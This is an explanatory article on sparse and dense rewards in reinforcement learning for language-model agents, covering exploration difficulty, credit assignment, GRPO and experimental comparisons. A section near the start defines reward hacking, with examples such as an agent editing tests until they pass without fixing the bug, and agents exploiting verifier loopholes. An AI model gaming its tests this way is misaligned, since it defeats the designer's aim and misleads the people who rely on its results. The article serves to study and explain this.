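# Sparse and Dense Rewards in Agent Training: Exploration Difficulty and the Risk of Reward Hacking

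## What are sparse and dense rewards, and what is reward hacking?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries something, receives a numerical score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The designer decides what earns a reward. A sparse reward is zero except at rare events, such as success at the end of a task. A dense reward gives the agent information at many steps. The choice between them affects how fast an agent learns. It also affects the risk of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way that does not serve the designer's aim.

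### Agents, rewards and returns

In a simple example, an agent starts at one end of a corridor of eleven rooms, and the goal is the room at the other end. Every room before the goal, including the start room, has one door to the next room and one door back to the start room. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move gives 0, and an episode lasts at most 100 moves. To get the reward, the agent must choose the onward door ten times in a row, and one wrong choice sends it back to the start.

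In standard terms, the room the agent stands in is the state, and going through a door is an action. The corridor is the environment, which returns a new state and a reward after each action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities; an untrained agent might take each door half the time. An episode is one run from the start room to the goal or to the move limit, and a rollout is one complete episode during training.

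Training does not try to raise the next reward alone. It tries to raise the expected return, which adds up the rewards from the present step to the end of the episode. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from step $t$ as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward the further off it lies. Take $\gamma = 0.99$ in the corridor. An agent that reaches the goal on its tenth move has a return, counted from the start, of $0.99^9$, or about 0.91. An agent that arrives on the hundredth move gets about 0.37, so the discount favours the short route. With $\gamma = 1$ both get exactly 1. With $\gamma = 0$ the agent is, in Murphy's word, "myopic": nothing counts except the very next reward, and the two doors differ in value only in the room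 beside the goal.

### The same terms for language models

Training a language model fits the same scheme. The model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms to a model that writes a single answer. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) applies them to an agent that works over many turns, issuing a command and reading the response before issuing the next.

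| Term | Model writing an answer | Agent issuing commands |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text so far | The task and the history of commands and responses |
| Action | The next token | A whole command, several tokens long |
| Result of an action | The token joins the text | The environment runs the command and returns an observation |
| Reward | Usually one score at the end | A score at the end of a turn, often zero until the last |
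| Episode | One complete answer | One complete attempt at the task |
| Policy | The language model | The language model |

Yang and colleagues note that when a model writes an answer, the discount factor is nearly always 1 because answers have finite length. If the only reward is a score $R$ at the end, the return from every token is then $R$, whether the token was key to solving the problem or just a comma. Working out which earlier actions deserve the credit or blame is called credit assignment.

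Tool use adds complications. In TextWorld, a text-adventure game in Wang and Ammanabrolu's experiments, the agent might write "go south" and read that it is now in front of a garden, but it never sees the full state of the game. The environment can run a command only once it is complete, so Wang and Ammanabrolu assign each turn's reward to the token that ends the command and give every other token zero. Episodes can also be long, and the largest budget they try for coding tasks allows 40 tool calls.

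How does a score at the end change the model? Many current projects use group-relative training, whose best-known form is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). An older method, PPO, relies on a second network, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt is going, and a critic can be about as large as the model itself. GRPO drops the critic and compares attempts with one another. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the steps. The current model makes several attempts at the same task, and a verifier (a program or model that checks a result and issues the reward) or a reward model scores each one. Each attempt then gets an advantage,

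$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the attempt's score, $\mu$ is the group's average score and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. The same advantage goes to every token in the attempt. Training makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

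### Sparse and dense as a matter of degree

Murphy calls a reward sparse when it is zero "for almost all states and actions". No exact cutoff separates sparse rewards from dense ones, but Wang and Ammanabrolu measure sparsity by counting steps per reward. Their three TextWorld settings give a reward about once every 10.2, 2.9 and 1.2 steps, and they call the first sparse and the other two dense. By this measure, the corridor gives a reward at most once every ten moves, and an agent that never finds the goal goes 100 moves without one.

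How hard a reward is to use depends on more than its frequency. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) compares three small test environments whose rewards are equally rare. Adding the same exploration bonus widened the differences between memory designs in one environment and narrowed or erased them in others. The paper therefore proposes definitions of sparsity that also account for what the agent must remember to earn the reward. Sparsity is still conventionally defined by the number of non-zero rewards.

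### Three things called density

Much of the confusion in this field comes from using one word for three separate choices: how often a reward arrives, how finely it is graded, and who or what issues it. For example, an agent might have to fix a bug in a software project with 20 tests.

Rewards differ in how often the agent receives them. The agent might receive a single reward when it submits its fix, or one after every command, for instance for finding a relevant file or getting a failing test to pass. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward scores intermediate steps. A process reward model is a model trained to score those steps.

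How to grade the result is a separate choice from when to give the reward. After the agent submits, the reward could be 1 if all 20 tests pass and 0 otherwise, or it could be the fraction that pass, so 18 out of 20 earns 0.9. The second version gives partial credit but still arrives only once, at the end. Wang and Ammanabrolu use these two rewards for coding tasks and call the second one dense.

Rewards also differ in their source. A fixed rule could check that the fix comes in the required format, a program could run the project's tests, or a learned judge model could read the code and rate it. Wang and Ammanabrolu compare rewards from real test runs with rewards from two judge models that write their own test suites. The source doesn't determine either of the other choices, since a judge model can give a single pass-or-fail verdict at the end and a test program can run after every command.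 Shen and colleagues therefore treat density, which they define as the number of positions in a response that receive a training signal, separately from source.

Published comparisons of "sparse" and "dense" rewards often vary another of these choices, or two at once. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) varies the grading. A model has to put the pieces of a document back in order, and the sparse reward gives credit only for an exactly correct order, while the dense reward gives partial credit. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train agents to handle retail requests by calling tools, and a program then checks the shop's database. Their sparse reward is 1 or 0, and their dense reward measures progress on the database fields. They also try an intermediate version with three levels (0, 0.5 and 1), and they separately vary how credit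 is spread over the turns of an attempt.

Other papers change several things at once. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) groups two different dense rewards under one heading. When the model has to produce a particular sequence, a fixed formula gives a finer grade based on edit distance, the number of small changes that separate the output from the target. For mathematics problems, the dense reward comes from a process reward model, a learned judge of intermediate steps. *FLARE* (2026) starts from a single pass-or-fail reward for a coding agent's finished work and adds scores for individual steps from a generative reward model, a learned judge that writes its assessment as text. This changes both how often the work is judged and what judges it, so a difference in results could come from either. *FLARE* also combines the step scores before it computes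 one shared advantage for the whole attempt, so the agent's actions still receive credit together rather than step by step.

### Task metric, training reward and reward hacking

The designer of a coding agent wants software that works. The task metric measures this, for example by whether an engineer who has checked the result finds that the bug is gone and nothing else has broken. The training reward is the number that training pushes up. Sometimes the two are the same, but often the reward has to be a cheaper substitute, because no engineer is going to review every one of many thousands of rollouts.

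Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, express the difference in symbols. For a task $x$ and an output $y$, let $r^*(x,y)$ be the true objective and $\tilde r(x,y)$ the stand-in that training uses. The gap between them is

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$$

On their account, reward hacking occurs when training shifts the agent towards outputs that score high on $\tilde r$ while $r^*$ gets worse. For example, an agent is reward hacking if it edits the tests until they pass without fixing the bug, but not if it tries to fix the bug and fails. The definition does not require intent. If an exploratory attempt happens to earn reward in the wrong way, training reinforces it like any other success.

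Papers use the term "reward hacking" slightly differently. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves it for exploits aimed at a reward or a measurement, and treats it as closely related to the broader idea of specification gaming, where an agent meets the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Wang and colleagues list specification gaming as a synonym or near-synonym. Both works describe a high score that does not reflect success at the task's intended purpose. Wang and colleagues add that the score often tracks real quality early in training but diverges from it as optimisation gets stronger. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

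A pass-or-fail reward for success often comes closest to the task metric because it scores the finished result, which is usually what the designer cares about. In the corridor, the reward matches the metric exactly, because the designer wants the agent to reach the goal and the agent is rewarded only for reaching it. A reward for signs of progress also assumes that those signs lead to success. Partial credit has a similar weakness. If 18 of the project's 20 tests passed before the agent changed anything, an agent that does nothing gets 0.9 under the graded reward and 0 under the strict one, which more accurately reflects what it achieved.

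Still, the quality of a pass-or-fail reward depends on its check. Shen and colleagues describe rule-based verifiers as precise within their own domain but brittle outside it, where an agent can exploit loopholes in the format, the length or the test cases. Wang and colleagues point out that if a verifier looks only at the final answer, a lucky guess with invented reasoning can earn the same score as sound reasoning. This may not matter much to a designer who wants only the answer, but the reward misses part of the task if the designer wants reasoning that people can rely on.

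Guides to reward design disagree about whether sparse or dense rewards are safer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes denser rewards as faster to learn from than sparser ones, but more liable to miss the quality of the whole. In the corridor, rewards along the way could guide an agent that has never seen the goal, but they would also give it something to collect besides reaching the goal. One way of adding rewards, potential-based shaping, leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

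## Why is a sparse reward hard to learn from?

A sparse reward makes learning hard in two ways. The agent first has to find the reward through exploration, which means trying actions whose value it does not yet know. Then it has to work out which of its actions earned the reward, which is called credit assignment. Either difficulty alone can hold up learning, and the corridor example shows both.

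### Finding the goal by chance

Suppose an untrained agent picks each door at random, and ignore the 100-move limit for now. Let $E_n$ be the average number of moves it needs when there are $n$ onward doors between the start and the goal. It must first reach the room beside the goal, which takes $E_{n-1}$ moves on average. It then makes one more move. Half the time this reaches the goal, and half the time it leads back to the start, with everything still to do. So

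$$E_n = E_{n-1} + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}E_n, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad E_n = 2E_{n-1} + 2.$$

Since $E_1 = 2$, the solution is $E_n = 2^{n+1} - 2$. For ten doors that is 2,046 moves, and for twenty it is about 2.1 million. Each extra door roughly doubles the wait. The move limit lengthens it slightly, because an agent that runs out of moves partway loses its progress. With ten doors and 100-move episodes, a random agent reaches the goal in about 4.4% of episodes, and the average wait rises from 2,046 to about 2,220 moves.

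If a signal after every move instead shows whether the door was right, and the agent remembers the answer, it makes at most one mistake per room. A mistake in the start room adds one move. A mistake in the second room adds two, one back to the start and one to return, and so on up to ten moves in the tenth room. At worst, the mistakes add 55 moves to the ten correct ones, for a total of 65. With twenty doors, the worst case is 230 moves, against an average of 2.1 million for the random agent.

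Training doesn't help a random agent that has never found a reward. *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) explains that if every reward so far has been zero, the expected return looks flat, so no action seems better than any other. Training works by changing the policy to increase expected return, and here it has no indication of which changes would do that. The agent therefore keeps acting at random, which has already failed to find the reward. The paper's best-known example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, a 2015 learning system that did well on many other Atari games, never scored above zero in 50 million frames of play. Later general-purpose agents reached about 11,000 points, roughly enough to finish the first level.

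The wait of 2,046 moves comes as much from the random choices as from the sparse reward. An agent that recognises rooms can notice which door leads somewhere new and which leads back to the start. If it prefers new rooms, it also reaches the goal within 65 moves, with no extra reward. Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, study an agent that lacks this information because it sees only each episode's total reward, not the states it passed through. They measure regret, the reward an agent loses over training compared with acting optimally from the start. Their algorithm's regret contains a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon (the number of steps in an episode), and they prove that some such factor is unavoidable.

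### Working out which moves earned the reward

Suppose the random agent reaches the goal on its sixtieth move. The last ten moves must all have been right, but about half of the first fifty led back towards the start. With $\gamma = 1$, all sixty moves have a return of 1. Training on that return alone makes about 25 wrong moves more likely, along with about 35 right ones. A discount of 0.99 helps only a little, since the first move still has a return of about 0.55. Over many successful episodes, training favours the right doors because successes contain more of them, but the signal is noisy.

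An agent can do better if it records which actions it took. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) treat each episode as an equation in which the rewards of the actions taken add up to the episode's total. Suppose three actions have unknown rewards $x$, $y$ and $z$. One episode uses the first two actions and totals 3, another uses the last two and totals 5, and a third uses the first and last and totals 4. The only solution is $x = 1$, $y = 2$, $z = 3$, so the agent can work out each action's reward without ever seeing it directly. Real totals are noisy, so Efroni and colleagues estimate the rewards by least squares, choosing the values that best fit all the totals. Their algorithms' regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy, grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards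 zero.

This method solves credit assignment, but the agent still has to explore. Every failed episode in the corridor gives an equation whose rewards add up to zero, and none of these equations includes the door to the goal. Efroni and colleagues therefore add deliberate exploration. They note that when exploration is hard, the simpler approach of adjusting the policy directly from episode totals can require exponentially more samples as the horizon grows.

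*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether more frequent feedback helps. It divides an episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments, with one piece of feedback for each, and compares two kinds of feedback. One is the sum of the rewards in the segment, plus noise. The other is a yes or no, with the probability of a yes rising along an S-shaped curve as the sum increases.

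For yes-or-no feedback, they prove that regret on the hardest problems grows at least in proportion to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)\sqrt{m}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step. With 20 steps and $r_{\max} = 1$, this factor is about 22,000 for a single verdict at the end and about 17 for five verdicts along the way. The reason is that the S-shaped curve is almost flat at its ends. A segment worth 10 and a segment worth 12 both get a yes more than 99.99% of the time, so the verdict hardly distinguishes them. Shorter segments stay on the steep part of the curve.

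Dividing an episode into more segments helps a lot when the feedback on each segment is only a yes or no, but hardly at all when it is a finely graded sum of rewards. With sums, more segments give more readings, but each reading covers a shorter stretch, and the two effects cancel. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) found this contrast for problems small enough to list every state, and Liu and colleagues extend it to large ones. Both results apply to agents that explore deliberately and to sums that measure the true reward without bias.

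### When every rollout in a group fails

Group-relative training cannot learn from a group whose rollouts all fail, because every advantage in the group is zero. *I-SDPO* (2026) gives the chance of this as $(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the success rate on the task and $K$ is the number of rollouts, assuming the rollouts are independent. With a success rate of 1 in 1,000 and 16 rollouts, the chance is 98.4%. Only about 1.6% of groups contain a success, so training needs on average about 63 groups, or roughly 1,000 rollouts, to get one it can learn from.

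In the ten-door corridor, about half of all groups of 16 random episodes contain a success. With twenty doors and the same 100-move limit, about one group in 1,600 does.

When only one of 16 rollouts succeeds, the advantage formula gives it +3.87 and each failure −0.26. This strongly reinforces the successful attempt, but every token in it gets the same advantage, so credit assignment is still a problem after exploration has found a success.

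An average success rate doesn't show how many tasks are in this state. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the rest, for an average of 10%. If every task had a 10% success rate, about 18.5% of groups of 16 attempts would fail completely, but the actual share is about 51%. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls tasks with almost no successes the "dead zone". On its hard set of reasoning problems, ordinary GRPO found a correct answer within 16 attempts for only about 35% of the problems.

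*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that loss and accuracy can look stable on the usual training charts while the updates do nothing. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 across checkpoints between the share of problems on which every rollout failed and the model's relative performance. This fits the idea that groups with no learning signal hold a model back, but a weaker model also fails more problems to begin with, so the correlation alone cannot show how much of the harm comes from the missing signal.

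### How much one result can tell

Information theory gives another way to measure the shortage. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) computes the information in a pass-or-fail result as its entropy,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, learning whether it succeeded gives $H(p)$ bits of information on average, where $H$ is the binary entropy, not the horizon. This average peaks at one bit when the success rate is one half and falls to almost zero when the result is nearly certain in advance.

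| Success rate | Groups of 16 with no success | Average information per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.002% | 1 bit |
| 1 in 5 | 2.8% | 0.72 bits |
| 1 in 10 | 18.5% | 0.47 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 85.1% | 0.08 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.4% | 0.011 bits |

The last figure averages over failures and successes, which carry very different amounts of information. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a failure carries about 0.0014 bits and a success almost 10. Nearly all of the computation therefore goes into attempts that fail, as expected, and provide almost no information.

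Long tasks also require more tokens for each result. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks that take a model about a million tokens, which it calls a reasonable guess. If such a task ends in a pass or a fail, training gets less than one bit of information per million tokens written. In ordinary pretraining, the model learns from a prediction error at every token.

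Reinforcement learning works on language models, even though this arithmetic suggests it barely should. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from that puzzle. Part of the answer may be that entropy limits how much information a result can provide but does not measure how useful that information is. A pretrained model can already approach a problem in many ways, and a few bits about which of them succeed could change its behaviour a lot. The low bit count is better evidence that training is inefficient at very low success rates than that it is futile in general.

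### The price of seeing only the outcome

Theoretical results can put an upper bound on how much of the difficulty is unavoidable. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares learning from recorded episodes that list the reward for every step (process supervision) with learning from episodes that give only the sum (outcome supervision). It proves that, if the data cover the relevant behaviour, outcome supervision needs more data by at most a polynomial factor in the horizon $H$, the number of steps in an episode. This means a fixed power such as $H^3$ rather than something like $2^H$.

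Their method fits a model of the step rewards to the episode totals, much as Efroni and colleagues do, and uses it to fill in the missing rewards. Any algorithm designed for step rewards can then take over. The central bound limits the error in the estimated value of a policy $\pi$:

$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathsf{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

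Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected total reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate from the fitted rewards, and $n$ is the number of recorded episodes. $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward models, one of which must be correct, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The sign $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant.

The state-action coverage coefficient, $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$, expresses the assumption about the data. It is the largest ratio, across all steps, states and actions, of how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state to how often that action appears in that state in the recorded data. If $\pi$ always makes a move that appears in only one of every thousand recorded episodes, the coefficient is at least 1,000.

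Jia and colleagues show that good coverage prevents the fitted rewards from being too high early in an episode and too low later while every total stays correct. Many episodes pass through the same state, arriving and leaving by different routes. For every total to be correct, the errors before that state would have to cancel the errors after it in every combination of routes. If the errors vary between routes, some totals will be wrong.

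Suppose instead that both doors in every room of the corridor lead onward, that one of them is worth a point, and that the agent sees only its total points at the end. An agent acting at random then visits every room and uses each door half the time, so $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ is 2. Any particular sequence of ten doors still turns up only once in 1,024 episodes on average, but the agent doesn't need to see the best sequence, because it can learn about each door from episodes where it chose badly in other rooms.

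*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that in problems like this, coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy can require on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes of outcome data, while the known lower limit for step-by-step data is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The paper's hardest case is a chain with one state per step and two actions, so there is nothing to explore and the extra factor of $H$ comes entirely from credit assignment. For a 40-step task, this could mean about 40 times as many episodes, which is a large increase but far smaller than a factor of $2^{40}$.

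The added difficulty is modest here because the outcome is a sum over steps. Ren and Xie also consider an outcome that is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. In the changed corridor, this would mean rewarding the agent only if it chose all ten doors correctly. They prove that learning can then require on the order of $2^H$ episodes even when $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ is at most 2. An agent that chooses nine right doors gets the same zero as one that chooses none, so failed episodes give almost no information about individual doors. Rewarding the number of right doors would remove the need for exponentially many episodes, even though the reward would still arrive only at the end.

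### Why an efficient algorithm and an exponential barrier do not conflict

Jia and colleagues start from recorded data, but an agent that learns by acting has to collect its own. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for this case. It considers every explanation that fits the results so far, picks the most hopeful one and acts on it. If the hope was justified, the agent gains reward. If not, the result rules that explanation out. The number of episodes it needs grows in proportion to

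$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ reflects how complex the candidate explanations are. $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, the coverability, is the best coverage that any single spread of data could give for all the policies under consideration. It is a property of the environment, whereas $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ also depends on who collected the data.

In the original corridor these two numbers are very far apart. Data spread evenly over the 20 choices, two doors in each of ten rooms, would give a coverage coefficient of at most 20. A random agent's data give 1,024, because the best policy always goes through the tenth onward door on its tenth move and the random agent does so in one episode out of 1,024 on average. With twenty rooms, the even spread gives at most 40 and the random agent about a million. The guarantee of Jia and colleagues still holds for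 the random agent's data, but with a coefficient that doubles with each added room.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm explores what it has not yet tried, so it avoids this doubling even when the only reward is at the goal. However, its guarantee covers the number of episodes but not the amount of computation. Finding the most optimistic explanation is a hard optimisation problem, and the general version of the algorithm is currently impractical.

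In the same paper, Chen and colleagues construct a two-step problem that seems to support the opposite conclusion. The agent knows in advance how its actions change the state. If it receives a reward after each step, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough, where $d$ is the number of dimensions that describe the reward. If it receives only the sum of the two rewards, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially in $d$.

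The bound from Jia and colleagues depends on both the horizon and the coverage, and the two-step problem from Chen and colleagues is hard because of coverage. Its horizon is 2, so even $H^3$ is only 8, but it has so many distinct actions that no single dataset covers them all well. An agent with step rewards does not need such coverage, because those rewards have a simple structure that it can learn from a few well-chosen trials. Adding the two rewards together hides that structure. Chen and colleagues show that the problem then becomes as hard as a known search problem, in which the reward stays flat until the agent's choice comes close to a hidden direction. The number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

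When coverage is good, learning from only the outcome is little harder than learning from a reward at every step. When coverage is poor, step rewards can sometimes compensate, but a single total reward cannot. In a hard exploration problem, the agent's own behaviour gives poor coverage, so the theoretical result for good coverage offers little assurance.

Coverage is particularly hard for language models. In the corridor, many routes lead to the same room, but a language model's state is all the text so far, so two different texts are never the same state. Jia and colleagues point out that state-action coverage then becomes essentially the same as coverage of whole sequences, which can be exponentially worse. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that an algorithm with only outcome rewards must, in the worst case, check a number of outputs proportional to the coverage coefficient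 for whole sequences. In its example, the starting model writes random strings of zeros and ones, and the number of outputs to check can double with each extra digit.

A pretrained model rarely starts from random strings, so it usually needs far fewer attempts to reach a reward. If the corridor agent already chose the onward door nine times out of ten, it would need about 19 moves on average to reach the goal instead of 2,046, and the coverage coefficient for the direct route would be about 2.9 instead of 1,024. For a language model that solves a task at rate $p$, the coefficient for its own successful answers is $1/p$, which is also the average number of rollouts needed to get the first success. It is 2 at a success rate of one half and 1,000 at a success rate of 1 in 1,000.

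## How much do denser rewards help language-model agents learn?

Experiments that make the reward denser while keeping the task fixed have had very different results, from a ninefold rise in success to a small drop. The results differ partly because some models succeed more often than others before training, and partly because "denser" can mean finer grading, more frequent rewards or a different source of reward.

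### Finer grades for rare successes

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* varies the grading on a target that some models almost never produce, one exact line from the film *Forrest Gump*. The sparse reward pays only if the whole line appears, minus a penalty for extra text. The dense reward is

$$r = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{D}{n}\right)$$

where $D$ is the edit distance between the output and the line, and $n$ is the length of the longer of the two. If a quarter of the characters need changing, the output earns 0.75 from this formula and nothing from the sparse reward.

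| Model | Exact line before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2-7B made no progress for about 40 training steps and then learned the line from the sparse reward alone, so a denser reward could add almost nothing. Finer grades helped the two models that initially succeeded about once in 200 or 300 attempts a lot. Qwen3-8B never produced the line in 10,000 samples and didn't learn it with either reward. In principle, edit distance can guide a model that has never succeeded, because it rewards any resemblance to the line. But an unrelated sentence can score slightly better just by sharing a few more common letters, and rewarding that may not bring the model closer to producing the line.

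The second task is a single problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its dense reward adds partial credit and comes from a different source, a judge model that reads each finished solution and looks for five steps towards the answer. The steps are worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, and a correct answer earns 1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of 128 attempts before training, 10.2% after training on a pass-or-fail reward and 92.2% after training on the judge's grades. The researchers wrote the five steps for this one problem, knowing its solution, and tested the model on the same problem. The result shows how much a nearly ideal reward can help a model, but a designer with thousands of tasks can rarely write such a detailed guide for each.

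They also tested a version of the model that they had first trained to avoid the correct answer until it never gave it. The dense reward raised this version's average score to about 0.6, but it gave no correct answers in 128 attempts. An incorrect answer can score at most 0.6, so the model was earning nearly all the available partial credit.

*Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* also varies only the grading. The model has to put two, four, six or eight missing passages back into a long document. With eight passages, a random order has a 1 in 40,320 chance of being exactly right and earning the sparse reward, but on average it has one passage in the right place, which earns a dense reward of 1/8. With two passages, the sparse and dense rewards are identical because either both passages are right or both are wrong. Training starts with two passages and works up to eight,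 so the model earns even the sparse reward fairly often at first.

The researchers then tested the models on RULER, a benchmark that tests how well models find and combine information in long texts. This comparison is fairer because neither reward directly measures the test score. Sparse and dense rewards gave similar results on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, but on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M the sparse reward did much worse than the dense one. The researchers suspect that training was unstable because positive rewards were rare, though they did not test this. They report no repeat runs, so one unlucky run could also explain the difference between the models.

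### Why three grades can be nearly enough

Zhou and colleagues study an agent that succeeds more often, Qwen3-14B, which completes about 37% of their held-out retail tasks before training. For each of five random seeds, they collect one batch of six attempts at each of eight tasks. They train every version of the agent on that batch, so the versions differ only in the reward and how its credit is spread. Their main score is the share of database fields requiring a change that end with the correct value, averaged over 19 held-out tasks.

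| Training reward | Score | Change from untrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 | |
| 0 or 1 | 0.484 | −0.038 |
| 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0.560 | +0.038 |
| Continuous, credit on every turn | 0.563 | +0.041 |
| Continuous, credit on turns with visible progress | 0.510 | −0.012 |
| Continuous, credit on random turns (four seeds) | 0.513 | −0.016 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage of finer grading to groups in which all six attempts fail. The binary reward gives every attempt in such a group zero, but a dense reward can still favour one that got some fields right. About 65% of groups contained a difference in score under the binary reward, against 90% under the dense rewards, which is about five versus seven usable groups in a batch of eight. Three reward levels are often enough to separate one failure from another and make a group usable, and they kept 96% of the continuous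 reward's advantage over the binary one.

This explains why the agent learns less from the binary reward, but not why training made it worse, because a group with no signal does not push the agent in any direction. One possible reason is that Zhou and colleagues limited the size of each update, and every version reached the limit. The binary reward therefore moved the agent as far as the others did, on evidence from fewer groups. Chance may also have played a part. The score fell on four of the five seeds, and if rises and falls were equally likely, it would fall on at least four of them 19% of the time.

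The gap between the continuous and binary rewards is better supported, at 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.009 to 0.149). The continuous reward also led by 5.2 percentage points in the share of tasks completed in full. This second measure matters because the main score is so close to what the dense reward rewards. The evaluation is noisy. When the researchers tested the same trained agents again, one seed's score changed by 0.159. They therefore compare versions only within the same test batch, where much of that noise cancels out.

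Concentrating the credit on the turns that made visible progress removed the benefit of finer grades. To exchange an item, for example, the agent must look up the customer, the order and the replacement before it changes the database. In 98% of attempts, all the visible progress fell on one turn, usually the final change, so the lookups got no credit even though the change depended on them. Giving the credit to random turns instead worked about as badly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that crediting all the necessary steps matters more than choosing the right one.

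In the main experiment, crediting every turn also increased the total credit. A further experiment, with 20 seeds and ToolACE-2-8B, a model specialised for calling tools, kept the total fixed. Putting all the credit on one turn lowered success by 4.8 points compared with spreading it over every turn. Spreading it over about three turns cut the loss to 1.7 points, and crediting every tool call removed it. In a simulation, concentrating credit worked better than spreading it only when the verifier could check about four-fifths of the necessary steps separately. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the retail checker can do this for about 15% of them.

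Denser rewards made no clear difference for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on the same retail tasks. It completed the necessary chain of steps in only 24% of attempts, compared with about 70% for the 14B model. All these comparisons with real models cover only the first update, because after that each version of the model would collect different data.

### When partial credit misleads

Programming tests are an obvious source of partial credit. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained Qwen3-8B on 90 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software problems, and tested it on 25 others. A pass-or-fail reward raised the score from 4% to only 4.2%, while a reward for the share of tests passed raised it to 22%. If each rollout had a 4% chance of solving its task completely, about 85% of the groups of four rollouts used in training would contain no complete solution, so the pass-or-fail reward gave the model little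 to learn from.

However, the score is also the share of tests passed, although they sometimes call it a success rate. The dense reward therefore trained the agent on what the evaluation measured, and the result does not show how many more tasks the agent solved completely. When the reward came from one of their two judge models instead of the projects' real tests, the score fell from 22% to 7.2% with one judge and 9.3% with the other.

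In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found no lasting benefit from partial credit when only complete solutions counted as successes. They trained three models for 768 steps and tested them on 403 programming problems. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and GRPO, partial credit sped up early learning, but the final success rates were 40.9% with it and 40.6% without. Qwen3-4B ended lower with partial credit, at 44.2% against 46.4%. When models had 16 attempts at each problem, those trained with a binary reward, which gives no partial credit, scored about two points higher in every comparison.

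Their explanation concerns groups in which every attempt fails, the same kind that gave dense rewards an advantage in the retail experiment. They took 392 problems on which no attempt in the group passed every test, updated the model using partial credit and checked whether a known correct program became more likely. On average it hardly did, because the attempts pushed the model in conflicting directions. In one example, a slow brute-force program passes 84% of the tests before it runs out of time, while a program with a better approach and a fixable error scores lower. Partial credit reinforces the slow program and discourages the more promising one. A judge model labeled 57% of the problems as having this kind of conflict.

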